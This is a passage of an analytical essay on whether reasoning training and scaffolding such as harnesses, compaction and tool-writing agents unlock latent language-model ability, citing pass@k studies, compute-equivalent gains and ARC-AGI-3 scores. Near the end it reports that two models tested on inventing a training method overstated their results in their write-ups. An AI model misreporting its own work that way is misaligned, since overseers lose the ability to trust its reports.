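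The trained model also often writes "Wait", usually before checking its work. When Zhang and colleagues inserted "Wait" at certain predetermined kinds of points in the base model's reasoning, its score fell to 4.5%. The trained model was better at choosing when to check, and a simple rule couldn't imitate that.

These results only partly support the idea that reasoning training releases latent ability. The base model could write 96% of a good solution, but the trained model chose the other 4%, and those choices nearly doubled the average answer's length. As in Hewitt and colleagues' chess comparison, those few choices may be the hard part of the solution.

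With 256 attempts, the base and trained models each solved about 61% of the problems, as Yue and colleagues' results would predict. But the hybrid solved 67.5%, a statistically significant improvement over the trained model. So the trained model's choices had some value that its own score over many attempts didn't show.

### Evidence for new ability

To show that training adds ability, researchers need problems that the trained model can solve and the base model can't. No number of failed attempts fully proves that the base model can't solve a problem. If it solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average, it has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

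In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), Chen, Zheng and colleagues followed problems that a base model with 7 billion weights had failed 256 times. Some of these became solvable during training, mostly early on. A larger number of problems that the base model could solve stopped being solvable, so the total number of solvable problems fell. A study that reported only totals would have missed the new successes.

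Chen and colleagues attribute the losses to training on the wrong problems. If one of eight attempts succeeds, p is probably around 1/8, so pass@256 is already almost exactly 1 (1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶). More practice on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it makes the model's answers less varied. When the researchers trained only on problems the model had failed all eight times, using a rule that still penalises wrong attempts when none is right, pass@256 rose above the base model's on harder tests.

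Their finished method raises pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, which is only three more problems out of 30. On three other tests, it matched the base model or beat it by less than half a point. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) instead uses a teacher when every attempt at a problem fails. The teacher gives the model a little help on a few of these problems so that reinforcement learning has some successes to work with. This raised pass@256 more consistently than ordinary training, although some of the new ability may have come from the teacher.

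At a much larger scale, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, trained a base model with a trillion weights and tracked how many problems it could solve at least once in 1,024 attempts. That number rose early in training and then levelled off, while the score for a single attempt kept rising. They call the first phase discovery and the second sharpening. But they describe the discovered abilities as dormant and the knowledge from the original training as a "rigid upper bound", so on their account even the discovery phase releases latent capability.

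The strongest evidence for new ability comes from outside school maths. *Beyond Inference-Time Search* (2026) compares models that write programs to solve an optimisation problem. With 64 attempts, the base model's results levelled off about 28.7% short of the best available solver. After reinforcement learning, the model came within 5.0% of that solver on its first attempt. A gap that size is hard to attribute to greater reliability alone, although 64 is not a large number of attempts and about a fifth of the base model's programs already seemed to use the right general kind of algorithm.

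In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested questions that need two searches, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. Within 64 attempts per question, the trained model solved 81 of 100 and the original solved 77. The trained model solved five questions that the original missed and missed one that the original solved. A difference this small would happen by chance fairly often, so it is weak evidence that the training added ability. The two models did equally well in maths, which the training had left out. Both had also been through instruction tuning beforehand.

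*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that models trained with reinforcement learning on families of coding problems can improve suddenly after a long period of little progress. This sudden improvement comes from continued training rather than from adding a missing part.

The 2026 studies narrowed the dispute but did not end it. When small models were trained fairly briefly on maths, most of the gain came from more reliably solving problems they could already solve on rare occasions. Training also enabled them to solve some problems they couldn't solve before, and this effect may be larger in programming and other tasks where each step depends on the last. Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion weights, so they are a poor guide to how much new ability the largest companies' much longer training runs have added.

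### Benchmarks and cost

| | Instruction tuning of GPT-3 | Reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| What earns a reward | Output that people prefer | A correct final answer |
| Typical effect on benchmarks | Almost none | Large, such as 34.5% to 76.3% on MATH-500 |
| Computing power | 1.6% of the original training | Probably a few per cent at first, then much more |
| Cost of each answer afterwards | Little changed | Higher when the working gets longer |

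Instruction tuning changed benchmark scores little because the test prompts already led GPT-3 to answer. Reasoning training also changes the working a model does before it answers, and a test prompt doesn't supply that working. Because this training rewards exactly what a maths benchmark measures, a large rise in the score is weaker evidence of everyday usefulness than the same rise would be after instruction tuning.

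Some of the rise is ordinary instruction following. Yue and colleagues gave their base models no worked examples, and the models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical answers. Chen and colleagues accept a correct result anywhere in the response, as long as the model has marked it as an answer. This rule raised the base model's scores on every test, and they interpret gains from short training runs partly as better instruction following. Before reasoning training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 64.5% on MATH-500 in their tests but 49.6% in Karan and Du's, which used different marking and randomness settings. The gain from training is about half as large when measured from the higher baseline.

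Developers once used about 100 times as much computing power for the original training (pre-training) as for everything afterwards (post-training), according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Around September 2024, new techniques for reasoning models made post-training far more productive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that with these techniques, developers can reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training can match a model that once needed $200 million and $2 million.

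The size of this jump can be put in years. Epoch AI says that the computing power used for the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, a tenfold saving is worth

ln 10 / ln 5 ≈ 1.4

years of growth. This is about as large as the gain that InstructGPT's small model showed over GPT-3, which was worth at least a year of earlier progress. It is far below the ten-year leaps that AI Impacts looked for. The estimate uses limited data and varies from one benchmark to another.

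Developers responded by spending much more on reasoning training. Epoch AI cites an estimate that this spending was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would go from 1% of the spending on the original training to matching it in eight months. Epoch AI did not expect such growth to last much more than a year. OpenAI probably used less computing power for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time, data and experiments to do the same with a larger one.

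Reasoning training therefore counts as cheap in its first months but not by 2025. Even the early figures leave out the experiments needed to find a working method. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on computing for research and training at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. Reasoning training is also a poor match for a missing gear, which is a small part added once, because it kept growing. Once GPT-3 could follow instructions, ten times as much instruction tuning would probably have added little, whereas developers kept finding it worthwhile to scale up reasoning training.

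### Whether GPT-3 could have been a reasoning model

The base models in these experiments all date from 2024 or later, so the results are only indirect evidence of what the same training would have done for GPT-3 in 2020. The way GRPO works suggests it would have done much less. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, a group of eight attempts has a 34% chance of containing at least one success. If it solves the problem one time in a thousand, that chance is less than 1%, and nearly all the computation is wasted.

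Tang and colleagues found a large difference even between two modern base models. Their trillion-weight model reached 89% on the 2024 AIME after 3,600 training steps, while one with 104 billion weights reached 72% after 5,200. The smaller model also needed an extra, hand-designed reward before it would structure and check its work. Interconnects also says that stronger base models are better starting points for reinforcement learning.

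The number of weights matters less than how good the model already is. Zhang and colleagues' training raised a Llama model's score on MATH-500 from 46% to 59%. The model has 3 billion weights, a small fraction of GPT-3's size, but it could already solve nearly half of the problems.

GPT-3's context window was also a practical limit. It held 2,048 tokens, while Zhang and colleagues' trained model used about 6,500 for an average AIME solution. MATH-500 solutions in Karan and Du's tests averaged under 700, so easier problems would have fitted. OpenAI might have improved GPT-3's reasoning by starting with simple arithmetic and moving to harder problems, but it would have had to deal with long stretches of training with no successes to reward. Reasoning training probably needed a better model than GPT-3, even though instruction tuning worked on the 2020 model as it was.

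## One model, different scaffolding

Instruction tuning and reasoning training both change a model's weights. A developer can also leave the weights alone and change the scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory or repeated attempts, or divides up the work. If better scaffolding could still greatly improve today's models, somebody might produce another jump in usefulness without training anything.

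### Gains measured in computing power

Ten extra points on a maths test and ten on a trivia test may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG):

CEG = C′ / C

C is the computing power used in a model's original training. C′ is the computing power needed to train a model that performs as well without the addition as the original does with it.

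Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model scores 50% on a maths test and that each tenfold increase in training compute adds 20 points. Giving the model a calculator raises its score to 64%. Gaining those 14 points through training instead would take 10^(14/20), or about 5 times as much compute, so the calculator has a CEG of 5. If a tenfold increase in compute added only 7 points, the same calculator would have a CEG of 100, although it would help users just as much. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that a high CEG can simply mean that extra training does little for that test.

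The survey used published results rather than new experiments, and many of those results gave only a lower limit on the gain. According to Epoch AI's summary, the typical gain on relevant tests was equivalent to using 5 to 30 times more training compute. The one-time cost was always below 10% of the original training cost, and often below 0.1%.

| Addition | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost of each answer |
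|---|---|---|---|
| Training to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates, none in translation | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Worked examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one group of tests, about 2 on others | None | 5 to 50 times higher |
| Asking for step-by-step working | About 9 on several tests | None | Up to 10 times higher |
| A trained checker that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 in maths | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |
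| An agent that tests and revises its own code | Over 10 in programming | None | About 80 times higher |
| InstructGPT's tuning | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many benchmarks | About 0.3% | Unchanged |

Training compute is growing about fivefold a year, so a gain of 5 to 30 times equals one to two years of growth. The tenfold saving from reasoning training falls within this range.

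The estimated gain from instruction tuning is far outside the typical range, but the figure of 3,900 is shaky. Davidson and colleagues estimated that supervised tuning improved win rates more than a 30-fold increase in model size would, and that RLHF then added more than a further 130-fold increase would. They multiplied the two, but OpenAI's direct comparison of the small InstructGPT with the full GPT-3 supports only about 130. Davidson and colleagues also call their figure overly optimistic, because RLHF trains a model on the same kind of preference that a win rate measures. Their estimate of the compute needed looks low too, since OpenAI's own figure was 1.6% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. Even a 130-fold gain would be well above the typical one, though it would apply only to following instructions.

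Several ordinary additions might together be worth as much, but gains don't combine reliably. The survey describes six changes that DeepMind made to AlphaCode, a system for programming contests. Together they raised the share of problems that one model solved from 6.7% to 12.2%, but three of the six slightly lowered the score when DeepMind added them. For a maths model, choosing the most common of its answers raised the estimated gain from 1,700 to 1,200,000 on a hard test and from 5 to 6 on an easier one. Davidson and colleagues consider some of these estimates implausibly high.

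SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risks, later tried to estimate a trend over time from the survey. It concluded that the data were insufficient and that researchers needed experiments on how well such additions combine. The best recent evidence comes from tests of one finished model with different software.

### Two settings and a puzzle test

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple computer games that come without instructions. A model receives a grid of coloured squares and a list of legal actions, and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people who are new to the game. A score of 100% means the model finished every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

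Models did very badly on ARC-AGI-3 at first. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in July 2026, although it had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the poor performance to the test's harness, the software around the model. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. The model could see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind the moves, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

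OpenAI turned on one setting that keeps the model's reasoning and another, called compaction, that summarises old history instead of deleting it. The score rose to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. Both settings were already standard in ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, replied that its official scores exclude company-specific settings to keep the comparison fair, according to The Decoder. By September it had decided to publish both kinds of score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while the adapted one preserves hidden reasoning and uses compaction. OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, scored at best 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapted one. The adapted run was also cheaper, at about $19,000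 compared with $26,000, whereas most of the scaffolding in the 2023 survey raised the cost of each answer.

GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, was the first model to reach 100%, according to ARC Prize's results table. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it scored 70.3% with the standard harness. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a larger gap, between 49.8% and 97.5%.

It isn't clear which setting matters most. Customers can choose how much effort GPT-6 Astra spends on reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that with that effort set to none, the model scored 96.7% in the adapted harness, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard one. With reasoning switched off, the model should have little hidden reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain may come from better handling of long histories.

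The standard test seems to have left out something the model needs, since a system that plays almost perfectly loses a third of its score when it can't retain its earlier reasoning. This gap is weak evidence of how much users stand to gain, because ChatGPT already retained that reasoning for them. The people who underestimated the models were those who relied on the official scores.

The models had also improved a great deal. On the games that ARC Prize keeps partly private, the score with the standard harness rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in less than two months. Assuming the harness didn't change much, the better model added 55 points. The adapted harness then added another 37, nearly the most the scale allowed.

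### Agents that write their own tools

More elaborate software can improve performance with the same weights. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a coding agent called Schema. The model writes a program that represents a game's rules, and the software checks the program's predictions against the moves made so far. If they are wrong, the model revises the program. It then uses the program to plan its next moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema, compared with 13.3% with the standard harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings.

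Zeng and colleagues reran every game that scored below 80, with more reasoning effort, and kept the better result. That inflates the score, but not by enough to explain the rise. If games were simply won or lost, a model that won 13.3% of them would reach only about 25% by replaying each loss once (1 − 0.867²). A bigger worry is that Schema's developers may have unintentionally fitted their software to the public games, which anyone can study.

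In August the chipmaker NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent software had raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100%. It credited the design of the system, "not model capability alone".

| Model, with weights unchanged | Plain harness | Other software | What the software added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 38.3% | Preserved reasoning and compaction |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 95.35% | A program of the game's rules, and reruns |
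| Claude Opus 5 | 30% | 100% | NVIDIA's agent system |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | Preserved reasoning and compaction |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | ARC Prize's adapted harness for Google |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | ARC Prize's adapted harness for OpenAI |

All of these agents play games, so they are only indirect evidence about software that helps programmers. The closest result for programming comes from the 2023 survey, where GPT-3.5 inside an agent that tested its own code beat plain GPT-4 on HumanEval's short problems.

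*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes building one such system, which ran an open model with 176 billion weights on limited hardware and scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard. The agents kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. Frieder also had to compress the model, speed up its output and, for some entries, train it further. He concludes that no single component explains the result. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding, because removing one necessary part can ruin a system that took many parts to build. The table therefore doesn't show that any single piece is enough to explain a system's performance.

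Schema's advantage was also short-lived. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 90% only with a program that models each game. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored higher with only a proper memory, and on games that outsiders couldn't study. By this comparison, the scaffolding gave the older model a lead of about two months.

### The argument for unhobbling

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the best-known case for more gains of this kind, which he called "unhobbling", in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). In his view, models learn impressive raw abilities in training, but simple obstacles keep them from using them. He counted RLHF as an early example of unhobbling and cited the survey's range of 5 to 30.

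His most useful evidence compares results from the same base model. He reports that on a set of agent tasks, METR found that GPT-4's base model succeeded 5% of the time and the tuned version OpenAI released succeeded 20% of the time. Better post-training, tools and scaffolding later raised this to nearly 40%. The improvements after GPT-4's release therefore added more percentage points than the original tuning had.

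Aschenbrenner expected AI to change from a chatbot into something like a remote colleague by about 2027. He thought this would require a model to think for much longer, use a computer as a person does, and learn a company's background as a new employee would. He also argued that the economic value of AI could rise rather abruptly even if the models improved steadily, because fitting a half-capable model into a business takes a lot of tedious work, and many firms might not finish before a much better model arrives that needs little fitting.

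This is a better argument for a jump in use than for a single missing piece, because Aschenbrenner listed several obstacles and developers have been removing them one at a time. Reasoning training dealt with much of the first obstacle, but it soon stopped being cheap.

Some obstacles seem to remain with GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants, and that it is highly useful to people who know how to "extract the intelligence". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said when announcing the release that the company had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with", and that their abilities were extraordinary even if using them took a little extra effort. Both describe a capability overhang much like the one that customers of the original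 GPT-3 faced.

If a model's skills multiply together to determine its usefulness, fixing a weakness like this in such a strong model could make it far more useful. OpenAI knows about the weakness and has promised to prioritize it. But the remaining problem may be hard, because the company has had more than five years of practice at training models to follow instructions and would probably have used an easy fix before the release if one existed.

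### Who is looking for the next step

In the early 2020s, few people were searching for better ways to use language models. OpenAI's contest for the best GPT-3 prompt had two entrants. By contrast, Faisal reports that 8,466 teams submitted 98,208 entries to ARC Prize's two competitions in 2026, for nearly $1 million in prizes. The winners have to publish their methods, so good ones spread quickly. ARC Prize (2025) had already documented several open-source "refinement loops", in which software has a model repeatedly improve its answer, and expected them to push AI reasoning further in 2026.

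AI Impacts' economic objection to sudden jumps applies more strongly now than it did in 2020. Since ChatGPT, every developer has known that a small change after training can be worth a great deal, and companies with billions of dollars in revenue have even more reason to look for one.

OpenAI's two settings show that people can still miss large improvements that take little effort. ARC-AGI-3 opened in March 2026, and OpenAI didn't publish its explanation for the low scores until the end of July. The company says other tests had surprised it in the same way before. But this delay lasted four months and affected only a test, whereas 22 months passed between the first instruction-following GPT-3 and ChatGPT. A step as large as instruction tuning is less likely to go unused for that long today, though there could be one that nobody has thought of yet.

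### Better base models, and models that look for new methods

Some of the recent progress comes from pretraining rather than from getting more out of finished models. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* published a record of the company's pretraining loss on its own code, which the models hadn't seen. The loss is the average of −log p over the tokens in a text, where p is the probability the model gave each token. METR, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), calculated from these data that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

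Researchers measure this loss on the base model, before any tuning and without a clever prompt or harness, so elicitation can't explain the improvement. If the loss falls by 0.1, the base model typically gives the correct next token about 10% more probability (e^0.1 ≈ 1.105). No fixed rule converts that into usefulness, and one company's code is a narrow sample of text. But the record suggests that someone who credits 2026's progress to agents and scaffolding alone overlooks the base model, as Habryka did with ChatGPT.

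The acceleration broke from the earlier trend and may continue. OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. If AI systems could search for new training methods on their own, they might find ones that need little compute much faster than people do.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether models can invent such methods.

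This is a single research problem, and a model that fails at it might succeed at another. A different harness might also have raised GPT-5.6 Sol's 15%, since the same model went from 13.3% to 95.35% on puzzle games once it had better software. But for now, people still seem to be much better than AI at inventing a method like instruction tuning.
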